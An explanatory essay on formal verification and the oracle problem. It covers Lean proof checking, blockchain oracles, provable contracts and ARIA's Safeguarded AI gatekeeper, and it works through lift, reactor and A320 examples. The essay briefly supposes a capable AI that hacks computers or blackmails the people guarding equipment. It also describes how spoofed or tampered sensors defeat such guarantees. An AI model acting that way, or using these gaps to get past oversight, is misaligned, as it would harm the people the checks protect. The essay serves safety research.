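# Formal guarantees for AI systems and the oracle problem

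## Formal proofs, smart contracts and the oracle problem

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, to show that a computer system meets a specification, which is a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. Some researchers want such guarantees for artificial intelligence. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed "provable contracts", secure hardware that would permit a physical action only after checking that the action complies with a formal rule. But applying a rule about physical actions requires facts about the physical world, which a computer can get only through sensors, databases and people. Blockchain developers encountered this difficulty in the 2010s and named it the oracle problem. It is easier to see in their programs than in AI because those programs are often short and run exactly as written.

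### A proof about a program

Take an insurance policy for farmers. If less than 50 millimetres of rain falls in a season, the policy pays 1,000 dollars. Otherwise it pays nothing. A programmer could write the payout rule as follows, where `rain` stands for the season's rainfall in millimetres and `balance` for the money in the insurance fund:

```
payout(rain, balance):
    if rain < 50 then return 1000
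    else return 0
```

The specification has a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The precondition requires that `rain` is a number no smaller than zero and that `balance` is at least 1,000. The postcondition requires that the result is 1,000 if `rain` is below 50 and 0 otherwise, and that the result never exceeds `balance`.

The proof has two cases. If `rain` is below 50, the function returns 1,000, as the postcondition requires, and the fund can cover the payment because `balance` is at least 1,000 by the precondition. If `rain` is 50 or more, the function returns 0, which is also the correct amount and cannot exceed the balance. Every number is either below 50 or not, so the postcondition holds for every input that the precondition allows. Testing cannot establish this, because trying ten thousand rainfall figures shows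 only how the function behaves for those figures.

The proof has two limits. If somebody drains the fund to 600 dollars before the function runs, the precondition fails and the proof no longer applies, although the function will still return 1,000. The proof also concerns only numbers. It would be the same if the programmer had named the first variable `x` instead of `rain`, because nothing in it connects that variable to actual rainfall.

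### Trusting the checker instead of the author

Proofs about real programs can be longer than anyone wants to read. Engineers and mathematicians therefore write them in a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language whose built-in proof checker, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the rules of the logic. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration that relied on Lean, describes the kernel as Lean's smallest and most trusted piece. An invalid step fails the check whether a professor or a language model wrote it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which describes a project where no human reviews any proof, calls this principle by its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. Readers still have to trust the kernel and the statement of the theorem, but they don't have to trust the model that produced the proof.

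A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers, is a very large example of this division of labour. L. Alpöge released it in November 2026 as 175,187 machine-written Lean files with no accompanying paper. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) compiled the whole archive in 52 hours and confirmed that the final theorem is the standard statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library and depends only on the three usual axioms. A critic named Nielsen had objected that one geometric condition inside the proof was defined as "True" and therefore had no content. Schiller found the empty condition where Nielsen had located it, and answered that a valid derivation may include steps that contribute nothing. A reader can accept the theorem without knowing how the proof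 works.

The "Validating a Lean Proof" section of Lean's manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends a stricter procedure for high-risk cases. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the file. According to the manual, this procedure still relies on some assumptions, including that the kernel's code is correct and that the person made no mistake in the statement.

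The first of these assumptions failed in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that could have let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one, and even under comparator. Ramana Kumar found the bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's note on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A separately written checker, nanoda, did not share it but had an unrelated flaw, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. This was the second such fix in a week. Patrick Hulin had found the earlier bug with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the note on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), but comparator protected against that one. Such bugs are a reason to run more than one checker, but only a weak reason to distrust machine-checked proof in general, because the faulty component is small and people can find and fix its bugs.

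An error in the statement is harder to deal with because, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it, the kernel checks proofs and not statements. A formally valid proof may therefore establish something other than what its author intended. If the insurer's programmer had typed 500 instead of 50 in both the code and the specification, the proof would still pass.

### A contract that runs itself

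A blockchain is a record of transactions, with identical copies held on many computers called nodes. In *Understanding the Blockchain Oracle Problem*, Caldarelli (2020) explains how Bitcoin, the first blockchain, works. A user broadcasts a transaction to the network, some participants verify it, and it joins the chain in a new block. A new block is added about every ten minutes. Adding one takes a great deal of computing power, so rewriting an old block would cost a forger far more than the forgery could bring in.

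A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves assets automatically when its coded conditions hold. Once the code is deployed, nobody can alter it, and the outcome is the same whoever runs it. The payout function can be written as a smart contract. The insurer locks $1,000 worth of cryptocurrency in the contract, and the farmer pays a premium. When the season ends, one of them sends a message to start the program, because a smart contract cannot start itself. If the rainfall figure is below 50, the money moves to the farmer. The insurer cannot delay or dispute the claim, and the proof above covers the whole calculation.

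The proof does not supply the rainfall figure. The contract cannot look it up on a weather site because, as *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains, every node has to be able to verify the computation independently, and a query to an outside source can return different results at different times. One node might get 49 and another 51, and they would then disagree about who owns the money. So somebody has to write a single figure onto the chain for all the nodes to read. The nodes then agree on what the record contains. Part of the accounting literature has mistaken this agreement for a guarantee that the recorded data are true, but *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024) points out that nodes do not verify the truthfulness of what others upload.

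### The oracle problem

The service that reports the figure is an oracle. Caldarelli applies the word to anything that provides a blockchain with outside data, whether a sensor, a company database or a person. The Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn introduced the term to the field in 2011, when he wrote that "as Bitcoin nodes cannot measure arbitrary conditions, we must rely on an 'oracle'". An early example was a will, where an outside party has to report the death before the program can release the inheritance.

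Definitions of the oracle problem differ in whether they emphasize trust or verification. Caldarelli's 2020 review adopts Curran's definition, a conflict between third-party oracles and the "trustless" execution of smart contracts, which does not require the parties to trust each other or a middleman. Under this definition, the problem is that oracles reintroduce a middleman. Pasdar, Dong and Lee (2021), in *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns*, also emphasize trust, since smart contracts cannot access the external world and need trusted services to bring them information. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, emphasizes that a blockchain cannot independently verify facts about the outside world. He calls the problem more epistemological, or about what can be known, than technical.

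The second reading is the one that applies to AI. A hospital or a power company may be content to rely on a middleman but will still want to know whether the middleman's figure is right. The problem can also arise without a blockchain. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) attributes it to digital systems in general and gives the example of a malfunctioning sensor that records inaccurate data. A system that executes its rules reliably cannot establish by itself that the outside information it receives is true.

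This is the inbound half of the problem, and Caldarelli considers the outbound half more insidious. A smart contract can transfer the certificate of ownership for a house while the former owner refuses to leave. It can take a customer's payment for electricity and order the delivery, but a cut wire or a failure at the plant can prevent the electricity from arriving. He notes that the contract would execute successfully even if the power grid did not exist. Beniiche (2020), in *A Study of Blockchain Oracles*, gives the simplest case, a smart lock that opens when a payment arrives. The contract can send the message to the lock, but it cannot ensure that the bolt moves.

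The crop insurance avoids the outbound problem as long as it pays in cryptocurrency, because the chain itself is the record of who owns that. If the policy promises a delivery of seed instead, the problem returns. A sensor could confirm the delivery, but its report would be an inbound fact, subject to the inbound problem. Even a perfectly reliable report would only partly help. If it established for certain that the former owner was still in the house, somebody would still have to call on a court or the police to get him out.

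"Oracle" has several other meanings in computing. In the theory of computation, an oracle machine is an idealised computer with access to a black box that instantly answers questions of a certain kind, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1939. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (Caldarelli and Ornaghi, 2025) points out that this model assumes the answers are correct. A smart contract cannot safely assume that, so this meaning is nearly the reverse of the one used here. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output in a test was right, and testers have an "oracle problem" when they cannot automate that decision and a person has to make it. Writers on AI safety use the word for an AI system that only answers questions.

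### Authentic, unaltered, true

Suppose a weather station reports 31 millimetres for the season, and the contract pays. The insurer may question whether the report came from the station, whether anyone changed it on the way, and whether 31 millimetres of rain actually fell. Caldarelli and Ornaghi list the first two concerns as authenticity and integrity, and cryptography handles both rather well. The station signs its report with a secret key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if an impostor without the key sends the report or if somebody changes even one digit after signing.

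None of this resolves the third doubt. Caldarelli's 2020 review gives the example of university degrees recorded on a blockchain. If a student has bought the degree, the document will still show as "authentic". Even specialists can easily lose the distinction between authentic data and truthful data. Beniiche describes a commercial service, Oraclize, that attaches to each piece of data a cryptographic proof that it is genuine and untampered, and concludes that this "elegantly solves the oracle problem". Caldarelli discusses the same service in a 2025 paper and disagrees, because such a proof can show that nobody altered the data in delivery but not that the data were truthful. Caldarelli is right, since Beniiche's conclusion holds only if the oracle problem is limited to getting data from the source website unaltered.

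In one real case, two farmers, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, tampered with rain gauges in southeastern Colorado between July 2016 and June 2017 to collect on federal crop insurance that pays out when precipitation is unusually low. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2024), they covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut wires and tipped over the rain-collecting buckets. Some of the gauges belonged to the government's weather agency. Both men pleaded guilty and went to prison, one for two months and the other for six, and together they agreed to pay more than $6.5 million.

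This was ordinary insurance with no smart contract, but a smart contract would have been open to the same fraud. The covered gauge was still the official gauge, so it could have signed its reading with the proper key, and the network could have delivered the reading intact. The payout function would then have returned 1,000, as its proof guarantees. The signature would not have revealed that the gauge was covered.

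Something similar may have happened in Paris in April 2026. An anonymous user of Polymarket, a prediction market that settles bets on a blockchain, bet $119 that the city's temperature would pass 64 degrees Fahrenheit on 15 April, and made a profit of $21,398 when the sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden spike. No other station in the area recorded one, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Forum users suspected that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service inspected the station and then filed a complaint for tampering, but that the police had not yet established what caused the spike. Polymarket moved its Paris bets to a sensor at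 another airport.

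## What provably safe AI proposals ask a proof to cover

The crop insurance contract takes in a single number and moves money on a ledger. Researchers who want provably safe AI would apply the same kind of rule to drones, DNA synthesizers and power grids, where both the facts it relies on and its results are physical. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, proposed one such scheme in 2023. In 2024 they and fifteen other researchers described a broader family of schemes, and a British government programme set out to build one.

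### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, assume that a sufficiently capable AI could hack ordinary computers and could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard dangerous equipment, but could not prove a false theorem. They therefore want the equipment itself to require a proof before it acts. An untrusted AI may write the proof, because checking it takes little computation. One checker they cite is only 300 lines of Python.

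Their scheme combines proof-carrying code, provable contracts and provably compliant hardware. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998, is a program that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain formal specifications. The computer that receives the program runs it only after checking that the proof is valid. A provable contract extends this check from programs to physical actions. Provably compliant hardware is any device that operates under such a contract. Most large AI models run on GPUs, and a provably compliant GPU could run only code that carried the required proof.

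Suppose a provable contract governs a delivery drone. The flight software submits a flight plan and a proof that the plan obeys the rules. A tamper-resistant chip checks the proof and any signatures the rules require, and powers the motors only if everything passes.

Tegmark and Omohundro present provable contracts as a generalization of smart contracts that relies on secure hardware in the device instead of a network of nodes. This helps with the outbound half of the oracle problem, because a smart contract can only send a message to a lock, while a provable contract would control the lock's motor. Tegmark and Omohundro write that compliance would then rest on physical impossibility rather than fear of a court. That is plausible when a rule forbids something, since a drone without power stays on the ground, but much less plausible when a rule requires a result. The hardware can release power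 for a delivery, but it cannot ensure that the parcel arrives. Cutting power also has limits as a way to enforce prohibitions, because a drone that loses power in mid-air falls.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A safety property without a proof must therefore fail in some model, and they infer that there is a way to violate it, which a capable AI may well find. This is right for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely, because the model in which the property fails is then a possible run of the machine. The argument is weaker for a machine that operates in the world, because the axioms must then include statements about wind, people and sensors, and the property may fail only in a world quite unlike ours. A proof from those axioms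 also gives no protection if one of them is false.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts the assumptions about the world in a separate component, the world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. The other two components are a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification.

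These proposals include a world model because without one a proof can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and its outputs. The payout function's specification, for example, requires it to return 1,000 when given a number below 50. People usually care about outcomes, such as whether a farmer with a failed crop gets compensation or whether a drone injures somebody. A specification about outcomes needs a model that connects the system's outputs to what happens next.

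By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from these components and meets three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or something comparable.
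3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximates them conservatively.

A model over-approximates a system if it includes everything the system can do, and possibly more. Engineers call such a model sound. For example, a model of the drone's surroundings might allow gusts of up to 60 kilometres an hour from any direction at any moment. Real wind is never so erratic, but if the drone avoids people under every pattern of gusts in the model, it will also avoid them in real wind, provided no real gust exceeds 60 kilometres an hour.

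The guarantee in the second condition is relative to the world model, so its practical value depends on the third condition. The verifier cannot check the third condition because it only compares the AI system with the model, so someone has to check the model against the world separately.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
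|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics. |
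| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. |

The proof about the payout function belongs at Level 5, but only because it makes no claim about rain. Most claims about physical devices cannot reach Level 5. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels within one system and mention sensors as something to model at Level 5, but it is hard to see how such a model could cover a sensor's accuracy. A claim that a rain gauge reports correctly cannot hold in every possible world, because someone can tamper with the gauge, as a farmer did in 2016 by filling one with silicone.

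Their example of a self-driving car is more cautious. The car would have to satisfy a full set of rules in the driving scenarios that the world model describes, and a smaller core set outside them. Runtime monitors would check during operation whether the proof's assumptions still hold, and hand over to a backup system if they do not. Their general defence of world models is that any safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

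### The words that refer to the world

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA, spread it by drone and publicise the attack with social media bots. They argue that provably compliant machines would block every stage. The table below lists those safeguards, along with some simpler ones from the same paper. The words in bold refer to things outside the computer that is enforcing the rule.

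| System | Rule | What the computer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesizer | Make no sequence usable for producing **pathogens** or **toxic chemicals** | The letters of the requested sequence |
| Drone | Do not **fly** without a proof of **safety** | A flight plan and sensor readings |
| GPU in a data centre | Run no AI program without a certificate that it is **safe** | The program and its certificate |
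| "Geofenced" AI chip | Operate only in permitted **places** | Coordinates from a GPS module |
| "Mortal" AI | Stop running after an expiry **date** | The hardware's clock |
| Social media account | Post nothing without proof that the user is **human** | A credential |
| Login system | Give no access without valid credentials | The credentials |

Only the login rule has no bold words, and whether it needs any depends on what "valid" means. A proof can cover the whole rule if "valid" means that a password matches the stored one, because the rule then concerns data. But if it means that the person at the keyboard owns the account, the rule depends on who that person is.

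The DNA rule can change in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues list a synthesizer that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the "low-hanging fruit". If engineers give the synthesizer a fixed list of forbidden sequences, it only has to compare letters, and a proof could cover the whole comparison. Biologists would still have to make sure the list contains every dangerous sequence. The broader version, which covers anything usable for making a pathogen, requires what the paper describes as a model of the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

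The GPU can check that a program's certificate is genuine, but whoever issued the certificate has to judge whether the program is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro would prefer the program to carry its own proof. They suggest that an owner might want proof that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. Each proof needs a definition of the behaviour it rules out, and the definition of lying, at least, has to involve what is true. Proof of humanness has a similar gap, since a credential can show that an account holds a certain key but not that a person is typing.

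Geofencing is also listed as an easy target, and its specification is short. A proof can show that the chip stops whenever the coordinates from its GPS module fall outside the permitted area. But if someone feeds the module a false signal, the chip can run in a forbidden country without violating its specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognize that they need reliable sensors, and the list of unsolved challenges at the end of their paper includes one to "create provably valid sensors". They point out that an attacker might hack a single video camera and alter its stream, so they propose checking several sensors against one another. They also call for a formal framework for measuring and improving the reliability of sensor data, and ultimately want signatures and checkable proofs to attest to the state of a physical system. The rain gauges in Colorado show why signatures alone would not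 achieve this. The challenge is also more basic than its place in a list of about ten suggests, because the secure hardware that checks the proofs would itself use sensors to detect tampering. A weakness in the sensors could therefore undermine the checker as well as the facts it receives.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the plan for what was to be the largest test of these ideas, a British programme of the same name. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has backed it with £59 million. AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of a physical system, such as a power grid, and a specification of what must not happen in it. People would audit every change to either document. Other AI models would train a controller and search for a proof that it met the specification, and a simple, formally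 verified checker would check the proof. Only a controller that passed would go into service. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

He gave an example of a specification, which reads as follows in simplified notation:

```
The probability that, for some person v,
    Harmed(v) is true in WorldModel(AIController)
    and Harmed(v) is false in WorldModel(DoNothing)
is less than 1 in 10,000
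```

The verifier compares two versions of the future, one with the AI in control and one where it does nothing, with all other unknowns, such as the weather, the same in both. It counts a failure whenever someone is harmed in the first version but not in the second. An AI that fails to prevent an accident therefore complies, as long as it doesn't cause one. Every term in the formula refers to the model, including `Harmed`, which is a property of the model's states, just as `rain` was a number in the payout function. The bound applies to real people only if the model accurately predicts what happens to them. To address this, Dalrymple proposed having teams of people audit the models, so that they could serve as a "root of trust" for the certificate.

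The planned applications included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and optimising clinical trials, and Dalrymple wanted at least one organisation to maintain a real deployment. His selection criteria favoured problems with many interacting parts and ruled out those where the main difficulty was a lack of scientific understanding or of detailed enough measurements. This was sensible for a first demonstration, but it meant the programme would mostly avoid the cases where the oracle problem is worst. Nine teams began the first phase of application projects in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

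The plan changed before a second phase began. ARIA had invited bids, due by 1 October 2025, for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper, but it stopped the selection in November. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that general AI models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every bid. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, partly because feedback comes much faster in information technology.

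In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical projects, in which software controls or informs physical processes. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA again gives the pace of AI as the reason. The original aim was to show a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

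In the revised *Safeguarded AI* plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so she puts more weight on making society resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In a call for proposals that month, ARIA argued that AI is removing the barriers to finding and exploiting software flaws, and that defenders must secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one chain of exploits. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

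These reasons do not include the physical world proving too hard to model. Ammann still intends to move on to cyber-physical systems in energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and is considering another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year. But the programme has not shown that such modelling works. The first-phase projects are running to their scheduled end, and ARIA highlights the results of one, on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply chain processes and identified promising applications, which it is now building and testing with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork, but still some way from a proved safety bound for a working supply chain.

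Proofs about cybersecurity still need assumptions about the world. In its *Safeguarded AI* funding call, ARIA asks for software with machine-checked proofs of its key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A threat model describes what an attacker can do. A firewall's threat model can be much smaller than a model of a power grid and everybody who depends on it, and most of what it describes is digital.

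### What cheap proofs change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing code to meet a specification and proving that it did. They hoped AI would take over both, and by late 2026 it had largely done so. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, with versions for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, a computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. The theorem establishes that no such method exists for the permanent.

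Everything in that theorem has a mathematical definition. Once a kernel has accepted the proof and mathematicians have confirmed that the statement is the right one, nobody has to measure anything.

Proofs about software have become easier to produce too. Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most real projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

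As a result, proof is no longer the bottleneck. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells formal verification, says the bottleneck is now specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Ammann comes to the same conclusion in her plan for ARIA. She writes that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people therefore need to audit carefully. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, thinks this limit will remain however good provers become. He argues that specifications never state perfectly what people want, and that modern programs are parts of larger systems spread across organisations that don't share their code with one another.

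When proofs are easy to produce, an engineer can test how much a guarantee depends on an assumption by changing the assumption and asking for a new proof. If the drone's proof still holds with gusts of 80 kilometres an hour instead of 60, the exact limit matters less. If it fails at 61, the engineer needs to find out how strong the gusts get. A new proof can't establish whether the assumption is true, so the engineer still has to check it against weather records.

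Careless assumptions also become more dangerous. If a world model contradicts itself, every specification follows from it, including the specification that the drone never hits anybody. An AI searching for any valid derivation may find one that relies on the contradiction, and the kernel will accept it. Ammann wants ARIA's toolkit to show hidden assumptions and counterexamples to human reviewers, who would have to vouch for the specifications and world models behind far more proofs than they could read.

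## How a proof about software becomes a claim about the world

The crop insurer wants farmers to receive money when, and only when, less than 50 millimetres of rain has fallen on their fields. Proving that the system does this requires adding a premise about the gauge to the proof about the payout function. Software engineers worked out the general form of such arguments in the 1990s, for lifts, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

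### World, specification and requirement

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, divides a project into a machine, which the developers build, and an environment, which is the part of the world where people will judge the results. A requirement R is a condition on the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about. World assumptions W describe how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. The specification S is narrower than the requirement, because it may mention only what the machine and the environment share, such as a switch or a sensor signal. The developers have a sound plan when

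```
W, S ⊢ R
```

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone, so if deriving R requires another fact about the environment, that fact was missing from W. (Jackson writes E, for environment, instead of W.) Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, writes that when it comes to requirements the environment is "the only thing".

For the crop insurance, the three parts are:

```
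W: The reported figure equals the rain that fell on the field.
S: The contract pays 1,000 if the reported figure is below 50,
   and otherwise nothing.
R: The farmer receives 1,000 if less than 50 mm fell on the field,
   and otherwise nothing.
```

The proof about the payout function established S. The farmers in Colorado who covered rain gauges would have made W false, but S would still have held. The derivation of R would still have been valid, but it would have relied on this false premise.

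Jackson's main example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the machine cannot observe the car's position. It can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so its program relies on two facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the machine cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears until the car coasts for 12 inches, the same program will still meet its specification, but the car will stop 3.75 inches above the floor.

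### The four-variable model

In this scheme, W includes the sensors, the motors and the laws of physics. *Functional documents for computer systems* (Parnas and Madey, 1995) separates these by following a signal through four sets of quantities. The monitored quantities, *m*, are the facts in the world that the system should respond to. The inputs, *i*, are the numbers that reach the computer. The outputs, *o*, are the numbers it sends out, and the controlled quantities, *c*, are what changes in the world as a result. Each quantity is a function of time, so the model can express delays.

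Engineers used an early version of this model in 1978 to specify the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft, according to Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2015), in *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model*. Their own example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor when the pressure gets too high. Five relations connect the quantities:

| Relation | Connects | What it describes | In the reactor |
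|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | *m* and *c* | What nature and existing equipment allow | No limits assumed |
| REQ | *m* and *c* | What people want the system to do | Shut down at a pressure of 2,450 units or more |
| IN | *m* and *i* | The sensors | A converter reports the pressure to within about 5 units |
| SOF | *i* and *o* | The program | Sets a variable to "true" or "false" |
| OUT | *o* and *c* | The devices that act on the world | "True" starts the shutdown |

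Parnas and Madey call the software acceptable if the following holds for all values of the four quantities:

```
IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c)  ⇒  REQ(m, c)
```

In words, if the sensors turn *m* into *i*, the program turns *i* into *o*, the devices turn *o* into *c*, and nature permits the combination, then *c* must be what people wanted for *m*. Software verification covers only SOF. Engineers and specialists in the application supply IN, OUT and NAT, and need measurements to know whether these are accurate.

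The formula is an implication, so it is true whenever its left side is false. Parnas and Madey point out that if a sensor breaks, so that IN no longer holds, "any software behaviour will be considered acceptable". They suggest writing additional versions of the condition for broken devices. A second version for the reactor might allow for a sensor that has failed and reads zero, and require only that the reactor shut down. The program would then have to satisfy both versions.

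Patcas and colleagues found that the condition can be too lenient even when every device works. For example, a converter might represent voltages between 0 and 5 as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a program might have to double the reading and store the result in the same range. The converter is slightly inaccurate, so 2.49 volts may come out as 126, 127 or 128. If the reading is 128, doubling it gives 256, which doesn't fit, so the program crashes or stores a wrong value. The software still meets the condition, because the condition only restricts the results that the chain delivers, and for 128 the chain delivers none. Their stricter condition requires an acceptable result for every input that the sensors can produce.

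### The accident at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died, and 68 people survived.

An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous if they deploy fully in the air, so the requirement was roughly that they should work on the ground and only there. But "on the ground" is not a signal that a computer can read. The A320 inferred it from the landing gear, by rules that appear in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994):

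```
Ground spoilers: both main struts compressed,
                 or both main wheels turning faster than 72 knots
Thrust reversers: both main struts compressed
```

Compressing a strut, the shock absorber in a landing gear leg, took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The rules therefore relied on the world assumption that an aircraft puts that much weight on both legs soon after it lands.

The crew had heard there was wind shear, a sudden change of wind, near the runway, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right against the crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The aircraft's recorder registered the left gear on the ground nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the pilots could not override the lock. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, took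 about four more seconds to start working.

According to the Main Commission, the aircraft was in working order, and the braking logic did what its designers had specified. A proof that the braking code met its specification would therefore have changed nothing. If the designers had written an IN relation stating that an aircraft on the runway compresses both struts, IN would have been false for those nine seconds. Under Parnas and Madey's formula, the software would then have been acceptable whatever it did.

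Accounts of why the computer failed to detect the landing often mention water on the runway. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explains that the tyres were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, and so could not reach the speed that would have released the spoilers. He notes that the official report does not say this. But his explanation assumes that one spinning wheel would have been enough. By the commission's account, both wheels had to spin, and the left one was not yet firmly on the runway, so it could hardly have reached 72 knots in dry weather either. The aircraft's high speed and bank explain the locked spoilers better. Leyman estimates that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, and the aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes. The water did reduce the tyres' grip throughout the landing roll.

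The accident also had causes that no braking logic could have removed. The commission said the cause was the "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew", and that the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual had influenced those actions. The crew landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, although their instruments displayed the wind and they could still have abandoned the landing. Leyman calculates that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres from the start of the runway to stop. It would have stayed on the runway if braking had not been delayed, stopping at 2,745 metres, or if it had kept to the airline's own speed limit, stopping at 2,700 metres.

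The commission recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would let the crew supply a fact that the sensors had missed. But the lock would then be only as reliable as the pilots' judgement of whether they had landed, and at Warsaw the first bump of the right wheels misled them into thinking the whole aircraft was down.

### When no program can be right

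A better program could have helped at Warsaw, because the sensors provided more information than the rules used. The right strut was compressed and the nose wheel was on the runway. Leyman notes that the larger A330 and A340 accept one main leg plus the nose leg as evidence of a landing. In other cases the inputs do not contain the fact the program needs, so no program can be correct.

Let A(*m*) be the set of acceptable actions when the world is in state *m*. Suppose that two states, *m*₁ and *m*₂, can both produce the input *i*, and that no action belongs to both A(*m*₁) and A(*m*₂). A program that receives *i* takes some action *a*. Since *a* cannot belong to both sets, the program does the wrong thing in at least one of the two states.

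This argument doesn't depend on how the program works, so it applies equally to a ten-line script and a superintelligent AI. Choosing at random doesn't help, because every available action is wrong in one of the two states. Memory helps only if the earlier readings differed between the two states, and in the four-variable model *i* already stands for the whole history of readings.

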